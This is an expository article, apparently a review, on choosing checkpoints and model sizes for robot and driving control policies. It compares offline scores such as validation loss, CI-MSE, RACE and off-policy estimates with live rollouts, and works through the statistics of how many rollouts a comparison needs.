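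To check the rule, Sun and colleagues applied the same kind of balancing to the measured pass@k values. On the threading task both methods chose epoch 350, and in the other settings the offline choice was close to the one based on rollouts. When they doubled training to 1,600 epochs, the rule still chose an intermediate checkpoint. These results are good evidence that the error quantiles follow coverage and reliability in these simulations. They don't show that an equal balance is right for a particular purpose, because the check assumes the same balance. A developer who will deploy the policy without further training may prefer a later checkpoint with a higher mean success rate.

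On a real-robot version of the block-pushing task PushT, early stopping chose the checkpoint from epoch 46 of 200. That checkpoint beat the final one by 10% on pass@1 and by 20% on pass@5. The test used only 20 starting states, with five rollouts from each, so both differences could be due to chance.

Changing the training data may also reduce the need to choose a checkpoint. Sun and colleagues trained a second model to generate new pairs of observations and actions, which made up half of the policy's training data. With this data, coverage no longer fell late in training, and the success rate stayed the same or improved. The final checkpoint was often as good a starting point for reinforcement learning as the one the quantile rule selected from a run without generated data.

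### A controller that gets worse if training goes on

For the imitation policies in these simulations, long training reduced coverage but usually not the mean success rate. In reinforcement learning from recorded data, it can ruin the controller. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, studied this on a physical cartpole that has to swing the pole up before balancing it. Their network estimates the total future cost of each action in each state, and the controller takes the action with the lowest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

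target = observed cost + γ · lowest estimated cost in the next state

The targets come partly from the network's own estimates, so they shift with every round of updates. The mean squared error between estimates and targets quickly became small and then fluctuated. Lange and colleagues found the error useful only for spotting runs in which the network learned nothing.

Lange and colleagues trained three networks from scratch on 134 recorded episodes and tested each on the machine after every four rounds of updates. All three performed well after about 64 to 80 rounds. Within 400 rounds, two of the three had clearly become worse, even though the learning rate was a tenth of the usual one to reduce this risk. They conclude that one can't run such training without any tests on the machine. The lowest, average and highest cost estimates spread apart once the network has learned that some actions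 lead to a balanced pole. This indicates when tests become worthwhile, but not when performance will start to decline.

Performance also fell noticeably after about 200 episodes in five runs, even though the controller kept collecting new data during training. The researchers left the cause for future work.

Choosing a checkpoint by a single live test was also unreliable. In one run, the controller from episode 74 had the lowest cost in its 20-second test. But in five tests of up to four minutes each, the pole deviated by an average of 1.68 degrees while balancing, compared with 1.24 degrees for the controller from episode 134. The controller from episode 105 looked fine in its short test but dropped the pole in several of the longer ones.

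The short tests also favoured early controllers. Each test began right after a network update, from whatever position training had left the machine in. As the data accumulated, the updates took longer, so the pole lost more of its swing before the next test and the task became harder. Lange and colleagues recommend using short tests only to find promising candidates, and longer, repeated tests to choose among them.

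## Does a larger model narrow the gap?

Developers also have to choose how large a network to train. With enough data, a larger network usually has a lower offline error and may also control better, but offline scores may still rank models of different sizes incorrectly. If success rises with size only up to a point while the offline error keeps falling, a developer who follows the offline ranking will choose a model that is too large. If both improve steadily, the ranking is correct, but the developer could have chosen the largest model without computing a score.

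### Size in familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2024), in *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels*, compared networks that control a machine from images. They concluded that all architectures perform alike in familiar conditions if trained properly, and that network size is the strongest factor in unfamiliar ones. Their 2022 preprint, *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?*, gives figures for 21 networks.

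Several earlier studies had reported that vision transformers handle altered images better than convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Vision transformers are the best-known type of patch-based network, which cuts an image into tiles and combines information between them. The preprint covers 9 convolutional and 12 patch-based networks.

Lechner and colleagues recorded about five hours of real driving in different seasons and at different times of day, and trained each network to steer on only the summer and winter data. They tuned the learning rate and regularisation separately for each network, trained for a fixed 600,000 steps without early stopping, and varied the brightness and contrast of the images. They also generated views from a car pointing off course so the networks would learn to recover. Each network then steered at constant speed in a simulator built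 from real recordings, with 200 runs per condition. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

No network crashed in summer or winter, so any offline ranking would have led to an equally good choice. A harder test might reveal differences between the networks. They may also have succeeded largely because the recovery data cover the states that a network's own mistakes produce.

In fall, in spring and at night, which were absent from the training data, the convolutional networks crashed in 28.6% of runs and the patch-based ones in 28.1%. This contradicts the claim that transformers or other patch-based designs are generally more robust. Size mattered more in some families. The table shows crash rates over these three conditions for the eight families that the preprint tested in two sizes:

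| Family | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| gMLP | 30.0% | 14.7% |
| ViT | 34.5% | 21.8% |
| Swin | 31.2% | 22.2% |
| FNet | 37.5% | 28.8% |
| MLP-Mixer | 29.0% | 21.7% |
| ResNet | 39.8% | 36.7% |
| ConvMixer | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| RegNet | 23.7% | 26.0% |

The larger version crashed clearly less often in five families. In the other three, all of which use convolutions, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Almost all of the benefit came at night, when the average crash rate fell from 56% to 37%. The rate hardly changed in fall (12% to 13%) or spring (29% to 27%).

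Model size is also a poor predictor of crashes across model families. A plain seven-layer convolutional network with about 4.9 million parameters crashed in 24% of these runs, less often than ResNet34, which is more than four times as large.

Lechner and colleagues repeated the comparison on Atari games, where the networks imitated a trained game-playing agent. When the images were blurred, darkened or otherwise altered, the larger network in a family earned the higher return in 19 of 32 comparisons (eight families on four games), which could be chance. In the preprint, they don't credit size and recommend more diverse data instead. In the 2024 version, which covers networks "from small to gigantic", they claim that size helps whatever the architecture. That claim is broader than the 2022 figures support.

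The preprint plots validation loss against crash rate but gives no correlation. The held-out recordings came from summer and winter, so the loss did not measure how well a network steers at night. Larger networks did better mainly under this external shift to night driving, and an offline test with night recordings could have covered at least part of it.

### When loss and control improve together

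The best evidence that offline scores can rank model sizes correctly comes from the self-driving company Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of driving. The models share one architecture and predict the movements of eight road users, including the car that recorded the data.

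With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model trains on fewer examples, so the loss is lowest at an intermediate size. If the computation grows tenfold, the best model size grows about 4.3-fold and the number of examples about 2.8-fold. As computation grows this way, the loss and the distance between predicted and recorded paths both fall steadily.

For the online test, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly trained the models further to follow a route, then ran them for 30 seconds in simulated traffic. Every tenth of a second, a model generated 128 possible paths. A rule chose one that was close to the others and made good progress, and the car followed it until the next choice. A run failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. As computation increased, the number of failures fell in much the same way as the loss.

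They suggest that other studies found no such agreement because they compared models that differed in architecture, loss and size at once. Cowling's results fit this explanation, since action error agreed with success only within model lines. But the number of demonstrations could explain that agreement. There is a similar doubt about the Waymo study, where model size, data and computation grow together. A developer who already knows how much computation was used may learn little more from the loss.

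The online measure also reflects imitation more than a plain count of crashes would, because a car can fail by progressing differently from the human. The researchers also used simulated drives to adjust how strongly each model's path selection favoured progress, so that all the models would be about equally assertive. The offline score therefore predicted the performance of controllers that had already been partly tuned online.

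Studies that vary only the amount of data have found similar results. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained on up to 8,192 hours of driving, and three offline measures improved at similar rates. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that each doubling of the data in that study brought roughly equal gains, both offline and online.

However, the gains can level off. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), behaviour-cloned policies stopped improving much in simulated driving after about 20,000 training scenes. Policies trained by reinforcement learning on only 1,000 scenes made more progress towards their goals and had far fewer collisions.

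The evidence on robot arms is more limited. *Critical Interval MSE* compares action heads (the parts of a policy that output its actions) with 175 million to 1.22 billion parameters. The rank correlation between error and success is −0.70, but it is based on only five policies, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Are larger networks worse calibrated?

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider image classifiers made fewer mistakes but were more overconfident. A large network can learn to classify every training example correctly. After that, it can lower its training loss only by becoming more confident. Raising its confidence from 90% to 99% cuts the log loss on a correct answer from 0.105 to 0.010. On new data, some answers are wrong, and the same increase in confidence raises the loss on those answers.

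Take two invented networks that choose between two options and always have the same confidence:

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new data | 78% | 80% |
| Confidence | 85% | 99% |
| ECE | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Log loss | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Log loss after recalibration | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The larger network has higher accuracy than the smaller one but worse ECE and log loss. After recalibration lowers each network's confidence to match its accuracy, the larger network has the lower log loss too. Without recalibration, a controller that hands over to a person whenever confidence is below 90% never does so with the larger network, even though that network is wrong in a fifth of cases.

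The link between size and overconfidence is weaker in newer architectures. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that recent classifiers, especially those without convolutions, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Within a family, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but better calibrated under distribution shift. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences between families.

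Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers built on large pretrained models were well calibrated, but this may also come more from the pretraining than from the models' size. All these studies tested classifiers on fixed images, so they don't show whether models of the better-calibrated sizes would also perform better at control.

### Fitting a small set of demonstrations

A large network can also memorise a small set of demonstrations without learning the task. Cowling scored the policies on 12 demonstrations that all of them had trained on. The policies trained only on these 12 had the lowest loss on them and the lowest success rates on the robot. The rank correlation between training loss and success was +0.86 across ACT's checkpoints, +0.67 for SmolVLA and +0.51 for π0.5, so checkpoints with higher training loss tended to succeed more often.

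Testing on held-out demonstrations reveals some of this memorisation, as when the diffusion policies' validation loss rose. But a large model isn't necessarily worse when data are scarce. With 12 demonstrations, π0.5, which has billions of parameters, succeeded in 16 of 40 rollouts, while the much smaller ACT succeeded in 1 of 40. With 200 demonstrations, ACT led by 35 successes to 29. π0.5 had already learned from other robots, and Cowling trained only the part that outputs actions, which may have limited memorisation. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that the better model can change with the amount of data.

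### Acting on old observations

Larger models usually take longer to compute an action. The delay between an observation and the model's answer is called inference latency. In offline scoring, the program waits for each answer before it moves to the next frame, so latency doesn't affect the score. In online control, the environment keeps changing while the model computes.

Suppose a robot has to place a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 metres a second. The robot executes one action every 50 milliseconds. A small policy takes 50 milliseconds to compute its actions and misjudges the plate's position by 8 millimetres on recorded images. A large policy takes 200 milliseconds and is off by 4 millimetres, so it ranks first offline.

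In the simplest scheme, the robot waits for the policy's answer, executes five actions, and then waits again. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, give the average age of the observation behind an action:

average age = (H − 1)/2 + L

H is the number of actions executed per answer, here five, and L is the latency in control steps, here one for the small policy and four for the large one. The robot can also compute continuously while it moves, and switch to each new answer as it arrives. The average age is then (3L − 1)/2 steps. If neither policy anticipates the plate's movement, and the two errors add up, the results are:

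| | Small policy | Large policy |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded images | 8 mm | 4 mm |
| Average age when the robot waits | 150 ms | 300 ms |
| Total error when the robot waits | 23 mm | 34 mm |
| Average age with continuous computation | 50 ms | 275 ms |
| Total error with continuous computation | 13 mm | 31.5 mm |

When the robot pauses to compute, the large policy is better only if the plate moves more slowly than about 0.027 metres a second. Continuous computation removes the pauses but helps the small policy more, because the small policy can update its actions more often.

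Wen and colleagues added controlled delays to three robot policies in simulated tasks with moving targets. When the targets moved at 0.1 metres a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds reduced the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. Old observations did the most harm in tasks that need precision, while pauses disrupted tasks that need continuous motion.

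*RAVEL* (2026) isolates the effect of the observation's age by using the same trained policy throughout. When the image used by the policy's vision-language component was eight control steps old instead of two, success fell from 46.89% to 31.11% over 450 episodes. Any offline score of the weights would have been the same in both tests. Refreshing that component's output every eight steps instead of every two, with the delay fixed at two steps, reduced success to 38.22%.

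Developers can run a slow model less often by executing more actions per output, but this delays feedback. In *vla.cpp* (2026), a policy succeeded in 49 of 50 trials when it executed 16 actions per output and in 19 of 50 when it executed 50. Developers can also train the policy to handle delay. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) starts each computation several control steps early and uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to act on the older observation.

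Some online tests omit latency too. Many simulators pause while the model computes, and if nothing in the scene moves, a delay mostly makes the task take longer. Wen and colleagues tested policies on moving targets and found that the best policy at a given latency depended on the task and the target's speed. They fitted a model that predicts success at untested latencies from a few trials, with a typical error of 5.7 to 7.8 percentage points. A developer could use it to compare settings on the hardware that will control the robot, but would still have to run some trials with each policy.

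## Which offline measures rank models better, and how much live testing is still needed?

A recording can't reproduce everything that happens when a model acts, but it often contains more information about control than an average error captures. Huang and colleagues observe that most frames of a demonstration barely matter. An arm moving a bottle can lift it high or low on the way, but it has to close its gripper in the right place. Demonstrations vary most during the transit, which also takes up most of the time, so the raw error mainly measures how closely a policy copies motion that has little effect on the outcome.

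Their metric, critical interval MSE (CI-MSE), works as follows:

1. A vision-language model goes through the video of each held-out demonstration. It marks the intervals in which the robot handles an object, works precisely near a target, or does something visibly difficult or risky.
2. The policy predicts a sequence of actions at every frame, so several predictions exist for the same moment. A program combines them as the robot would, usually by averaging (temporal ensembling).
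3. Within the marked intervals, the program compares predicted and demonstrated actions. In the simulated tasks, a predicted action may be matched to one a step earlier or later, so closing the gripper slightly early costs little.
4. The score is the median error over the marked frames.

Suppose 10 of a demonstration's 100 frames are critical. Policy P has an error of 0.04 on each ordinary frame and 0.01 on each critical frame, while policy Q has errors of 0.02 and 0.05. Q ranks first by median error over all frames (0.02 versus 0.04), but P ranks first by median error over the critical frames (0.01 versus 0.05).

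Huang and colleagues tested 27 policies on 49 simulated tasks. The rank correlation (rho) with success was −0.87 for CI-MSE and −0.61 for raw error, where −1 would be perfect. The policy with the lowest raw error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often than the best one, which CI-MSE picked correctly. The table splits the policies by what differs between them:

| What differs | Policies | Rho, raw error | Rho, CI-MSE | Regret, raw error |
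|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 25.8 points |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 | 9.2 points |
| Training steps | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 | 1.3 points |
| Action-head size | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 2.9 points |
| Vision-language backbone | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 | 0.8 points |

CI-MSE had zero regret in every group. Raw error ranked the policies almost exactly backwards when they differed in the amount of training data. This reversal isn't universal, because more demonstrations on Cowling's arm lowered ACT's error and raised its success rate. The groups are also small, and a random ranking would put three policies in the right order one time in six. The pooled result is stronger evidence, but the success rates span at least 42.5 points, which makes the policies easier to rank than close competitors.

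Most of the improvement comes from measuring raw error only during critical intervals, which moves rho from −0.61 to −0.78. Combining predictions alone gives −0.67, and allowing timing differences alone gives −0.68. The intervals don't need to be marked exactly, because shifting them by up to 40% of their length had little effect. The settings that Huang and colleagues used were also the best in a sweep over the same 27 policies, so −0.87 may slightly overstate the correlation, but nearby settings also ranked the policies better than raw error did.

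The advantage was less even when conditions differed from those in training:

| New condition | Rho, raw error | Rho, CI-MSE | Regret, raw error | Regret, CI-MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects outside the trained area | −0.77 | −0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| New background and table texture | −0.68 | −0.66 | 12.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Tasks absent from training | −0.36 | −0.69 | 12.0 points | 12.0 points |

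The held-out demonstrations in these tests also came from the new conditions, so a developer would first have to record demonstrations under those conditions. Many policies rarely succeeded with the new textures or tasks, so there was little difference in success to rank them by.

Huang and colleagues compared four policies on a real robot arm in each of eight tests. In four of the tests, the same operators had recorded the training and validation data. CI-MSE ranked the policies perfectly in three of these, and its rank correlation (rho) was −0.40 in the fourth. In the other four tests, different people had recorded the validation data, and rho ranged from −1.00 to +0.40. When the operators differ, a policy can score badly because it learned one operator's style and the validation data contain another's.

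CI-MSE also penalises valid solutions that don't appear in the demonstrations, and it suits short tasks better than those that need planning or memory. It can miss failures outside the marked intervals. For example, the idle frames before the first movement would probably go unmarked, so they would not affect the score of a policy that never starts.

### Making earlier mistakes count for more

CI-MSE scores each critical frame separately, although an arm that has missed the bottle never reaches the frames that follow. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, propose a score for checkpoints that takes this into account:

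1. For each frame of a successful held-out run, compute the deviation δ between the predicted and recorded actions, separately for each group of movements, such as translation and rotation.
2. Find similar frames in the held-out runs and measure how much the recorded actions there differ from one another. A chosen quantile of these differences is the threshold η.
3. Give a deviation within the threshold a score of 1, and a larger one a score of exp(−(δ/η − 1)).
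4. Combine the groups into one score per frame, giving the lowest more influence.
5. Multiply each frame's score by those of all earlier frames, then average the products over the run and over all runs.

The threshold is wide where successful runs differ, as in free movement, and narrow where they agree, as in placing an object. RACE uses camera images and the robot's position readings to find similar frames, but it doesn't need a vision-language model to mark the sensitive moments.

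A frame that deviates by twice the threshold scores 0.37. If the other nine frames of a ten-frame run score 1, the run's total is 0.43 when the deviation occurs at frame 2 and 0.87 when it occurs at frame 9. A plain average would be 0.94 in both cases.

Kim and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated two-armed tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. They measured each checkpoint's success over 200 rollouts and gave each metric ten successful held-out demonstrations. Higher RACE scores are better, so here a rho of +1 is perfect, and the other metrics have their signs flipped to match:

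| Metric | Rho | Best checkpoint ranked first | In top three | In top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 44% | 75% | 95% |
| Off-manifold norm | 0.60 | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 31% | 59% | 75% |
| Squared action error | −0.22 | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| Random order | 0 | 8% | 25% | 42% |

The off-manifold norm counts only the part of an error that points away from the actions experts took in similar states. Squared action error did no better than chance, which is a reason for caution about Cowling's suggestion to use action error to decide when to stop training. Validation loss did better here, but its rho is uncertain (0.01 to 0.93), so RACE's advantage over it is less clear than the averages suggest. The gap between the two widened when the held-out runs came from another policy with noise added to its actions. In that test, rho was 0.78 for RACE and −0.47 for validation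 loss.

In another test, Kim and colleagues degraded one policy by adding either a little noise to all its actions or more noise only when the robot aligns a box lid. The squared error changed by about 2.5% in both cases. The even noise lowered success by 4 percentage points and the RACE score by 1.4%. The concentrated noise lowered success by 40 percentage points and the RACE score by 52.7%.

They also ran 1,800 rollouts on a real arm, with ten checkpoints for each of three tasks and two kinds of policy. RACE's ranking agreed with the success rates for both kinds. Validation loss and squared error ranked the diffusion policy's checkpoints in nearly reverse order, but worked moderately well for π0.5.

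Much of the benefit comes from varying the threshold by state. On four of the simulated tasks, rho was 0.76 for the full method, 0.63 without the running product, and 0.42 with the same threshold in every state. Kim and colleagues also tuned some of RACE's settings for each task. With shared settings, rho across all tasks and sources of held-out runs fell from 0.80 to 0.69. A developer with a new task and no rollouts can't tune these settings, so 0.69 is the more realistic figure. It is still well above the off-manifold norm's average of 0.48.

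Variation among successful actions is only a proxy for which errors a policy can recover from. RACE also doesn't estimate the success rate. Like the quantile rule of Sun and colleagues, it has so far ranked only checkpoints from the same training run, so nobody knows whether it can compare model families.

### Estimating a return from a log

CI-MSE and RACE measure resemblance to successful runs. If a log also contains rewards, one can try to estimate a new policy's return directly from data that another policy collected. This is called off-policy evaluation, and its basic method is importance weighting.

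Suppose a robot turns left or right twice and earns a reward of 1 only if it goes right both times. The policy that produced the log chose each direction with a probability of 50%, so a quarter of its runs succeeded. The new policy goes right 90% of the time. Each recorded run gets the weight

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the new policy's probability of the recorded action and μ is the old policy's:

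| Run | Share of log | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 25% | 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 | 1 |
| Right, left | 25% | 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 0 |
| Left, right | 25% | 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 | 0 |
| Left, left | 25% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 |

The average of weight times reward is 0.25 × 3.24 = 0.81. This equals the new policy's true success rate, 0.9², even though that policy has never been run.

The weights multiply across steps, so the average squared weight is 1.64 for one step and 1.64ᵀ for T steps, and n recorded runs are equivalent to roughly n/1.64ᵀ equally weighted ones. Ten thousand recorded runs are equivalent to about 3,700 when each run has two steps, 71 when it has ten, and less than one when it has 20, which is one second of operation for a robot that acts every 50 milliseconds.

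Importance weighting also needs coverage. According to the lecture notes *Off-Policy Evaluation*, the old policy must have had some chance of taking any action that the new one might take in the same situation. If the old policy always went left at the second turn, the log would contain no successes, and the estimate would be 0 however many runs it held. In this case, the problem is detectable from the weights, which would average only 0.1 when they should average 1. Human demonstrations often fail the coverage condition, since a skilled demonstrator may take nearly the same action each time, and nobody knows the probabilities of the alternatives.

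Marginalised importance weighting avoids the long product. It weights each recorded state-action pair by how often the new policy would visit it relative to how often it appears in the log. These ratios have to be estimated, but they must satisfy the adjoint Bellman equation, under which the visits to a state equal the runs that start there plus the arrivals from earlier states, with later visits discounted.

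*Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) uses this rule to correct the estimates. For example, among all state-action pairs with an estimated ratio of 3, the ratio that the rule implies should also average 3. The method adjusts the estimates towards this agreement without reversing their order.

In tests with four estimators, the correction reduced the average error in the estimated value from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL, a collection of recorded data from simulated robots, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on a version of CartPole. It helped in 11 of the 12 D4RL settings, but its effect depended on coverage. The error fell by 81% where the effective sample size was at least half the size of the data, but rose by 17% where the effective sample size was lowest.

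The correction improved the calibration of one estimator, neural FORE, but raised its error from 0.465 to 1.03 on D4RL and from 0.123 to 0.133 on CartPole. FORE had been the most accurate of the four estimators before correction, so a developer would have done better to use it uncorrected. The study also measures errors in value rather than ranking, and an estimator that overrates every policy by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

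Yang, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection*, tested off-policy evaluation as a way to choose a model. They had 150 dynamics models for each of several simulated robots and trained policies inside them. Their off-policy method learns a value function from the log and does not use importance weights. The table shows the return of the policy that each method led to:

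| Robot | Best model | Lowest validation loss | Highest off-policy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,073 | 821 | 495 |
| Walker2d | 4,002 | 39 | 3,618 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,607 | 5,978 | 4,355 |

Off-policy evaluation avoided a disaster on Walker2d but chose worse than validation loss on the other two.

### One score, several explanations

A policy can score well offline because it is better, because the logged data differ from the conditions of use, or because of what the dataset happens to cover. The ICML 2026 position paper *Position: Offline-Dataset Evaluation for Online Decision-Making Needs an Identification Standard* argues that the score alone can't separate these explanations, since any combination of them can produce the same score. It proposes four items that authors should disclose.

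Suppose the log in the two-turn example lacks coverage because it contains only left turns at the second junction. An evaluator fills the gap with a learned model and estimates a success rate of 0.81. The policy's true success rate is 0.81 in a world where going right twice succeeds, but 0 in one where a wall blocks the second right turn. Both worlds produce the same log and the same estimate, so more data from the old policy would not help.

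The claim is too strong for the original log, where the old policy tried both directions. If the environment stays the same, which no log can guarantee, the action probabilities and recorded rewards together determine the new policy's value, apart from sampling noise. The argument is therefore stronger against a score reported alone than against one reported with evidence of coverage.

Kim and colleagues' noise experiment also fits the argument, because success fell a little in one case and a lot in the other, although their squared errors were nearly equal. But RACE separated the two cases using recordings alone, so when offline evaluation fails to distinguish explanations, the metric can be at fault even if the data are sufficient. Ranking models also requires less than explaining their scores, since a change in conditions that lowers every candidate's success equally leaves the ranking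 unchanged. Self-induced shift is more of a threat to the ranking because it differs between candidates.

### How many rollouts does a comparison need?

Only live tests measure success directly, and small ones are imprecise. The standard error of a success rate p from n rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 16 percentage points for ten rollouts at p = 50%. To compare two policies, one needs roughly

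n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

rollouts of each. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between equal policies to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one:

| True success rates | Rollouts per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 60% and 80% | 79 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 75% and 80% | 1,090 |

Halving the difference between two success rates roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed to detect it. At two minutes per rollout, including the reset, distinguishing a 70% success rate from an 80% one takes over 19 hours of robot time.

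Choosing a policy takes less evidence than proving that it is better. If two policies succeed 80% and 70% of the time and each gets ten rollouts, the better one scores higher 60% of the time, ties 18% of the time, and scores lower 22% of the time. A developer who picks the higher scorer and breaks ties at random is right in 69% of cases, and loses about 3 percentage points of success rate on average compared with always picking the better policy. With 50 rollouts each, the choice is right in about 88% of cases. Sequential tests can save rollouts by stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

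Which training method is best also depends on how many policies a developer can test live. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* proposes reporting the expected performance of the best policy found with a given budget of live tests. Suppose that one method always produces policies with 70% success, while another produces a 90% policy a quarter of the time and a 50% policy otherwise. If live tests were exact, the best policy found with the second method would average 60% success with one policy tested, 67.5% with two, and 73% with three, so the second method is better only if the developer can test at least three policies.

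### Spending a small budget on the leading candidates

Testing every candidate equally wastes rollouts on poor ones. With eight policies and 96 rollouts, an equal split gives each policy 12. An alternative is to run each policy four times, run the best four another eight times each, and then run the best two another 16 times each. These two finalists then have 28 rollouts each, which lowers the largest possible standard error from 14 to 9 percentage points. However, four unlucky rollouts could eliminate the best policy in the first round.

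Yang and colleagues use a more elaborate scheme, Bayesian optimisation, which also learns about models that it hasn't tested:

1. Choose a dynamics model at random, train a policy in it, and run that policy live for a few episodes.
2. On 1,000 recorded states, measure how far each other model's predictions are from those of the tested model.
3. Estimate every model's return from the live results so far, assuming that models with similar predictions lead to policies with similar returns. The estimate is more uncertain for models unlike any that have been tested.
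4. Next, test the model with the highest sum of estimated return and a multiple of its uncertainty. Then repeat from step 2.

If the multiple is 1, a model estimated at 50 ± 20 is tested before one at 60 ± 5, because it might turn out to be much better. As results accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the tests concentrate on models near the best one found.

The table shows the average regret over nine datasets from three simulated robots, where 0 means choosing the best of the 150 models and 100 means a return of zero:

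| Selection method | Live episodes | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | 0 | 46.5 |
| Highest off-policy estimate | 0 | 42.2 |
| Active selection, 5 models tested | 25 | 27.7 |
| Active selection, 10 models tested | 50 | 22.2 |
| Active selection, 20 models tested | 100 | 15.7 |

Twenty-five episodes are at most 2.5% of the million steps in each dataset, and 100 episodes are at most 10%. Testing random models for as long gave worse results, so the assumption about similar models helped. On one Walker2d dataset, however, active selection's regret was still 74.3 after testing 20 models, while off-policy evaluation had a regret of 19.4 without any live tests. When a simulated hand had to turn a pen, active selection needed to test more than five models to beat validation loss on average.

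Each test also requires training a new policy, which can take more resources than running the episodes. The first model is chosen at random, so starting with the models that look best offline might save some of the early tests, though Yang and colleagues didn't try this.

### A procedure for choosing a model

*From Offline Evidence to Online Action*, another position paper, asks what the offline evidence justifies: deployment, a targeted test, a restricted trial, or waiting. *From Offline Evidence to Online Action* bases the answer on the evidence's relevance, its reliability, and whether it carries over to the conditions of use. For most of the models discussed so far, the answer would be a targeted test, which a developer can organise as follows:

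1. Decide which difference in success would matter, and how many rollouts are affordable.
2. Check that the held-out recordings match the planned conditions and the training data's operators. For off-policy estimates, check the coverage as well.
3. Rank the candidates offline within each model family, and shortlist the best few from every family. Offline scores are least reliable between families.
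4. Run the shortlist live from the same starting states in random order, preferably with an operator who doesn't know which policy is running. After a short first round, give the remaining rollouts to the leaders.
5. Run the winner again to estimate its success rate, because the highest of several noisy results is probably too high.
6. Record how each failed rollout failed.

The number of checkpoints that need live testing depends on the offline metric used to shortlist them. In the RACE simulations, a shortlist of five of the 12 checkpoints would have left out the best one in about 5% of training runs, and a shortlist of three would have left it out in 25%.

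Different types of failure are worth counting separately because they need different fixes. For example, the success rate alone doesn't show that Cowling's SmolVLA often never started. A failure that common shows up quickly. At the rate in that study, there is only about a 0.2% chance of not seeing it in ten rollouts. Rare failures need far longer tests. If a policy completes 30 rollouts without a collision, its true collision rate could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence), so a test long enough to identify the more successful policy may be much too short to show that that policy is safe.
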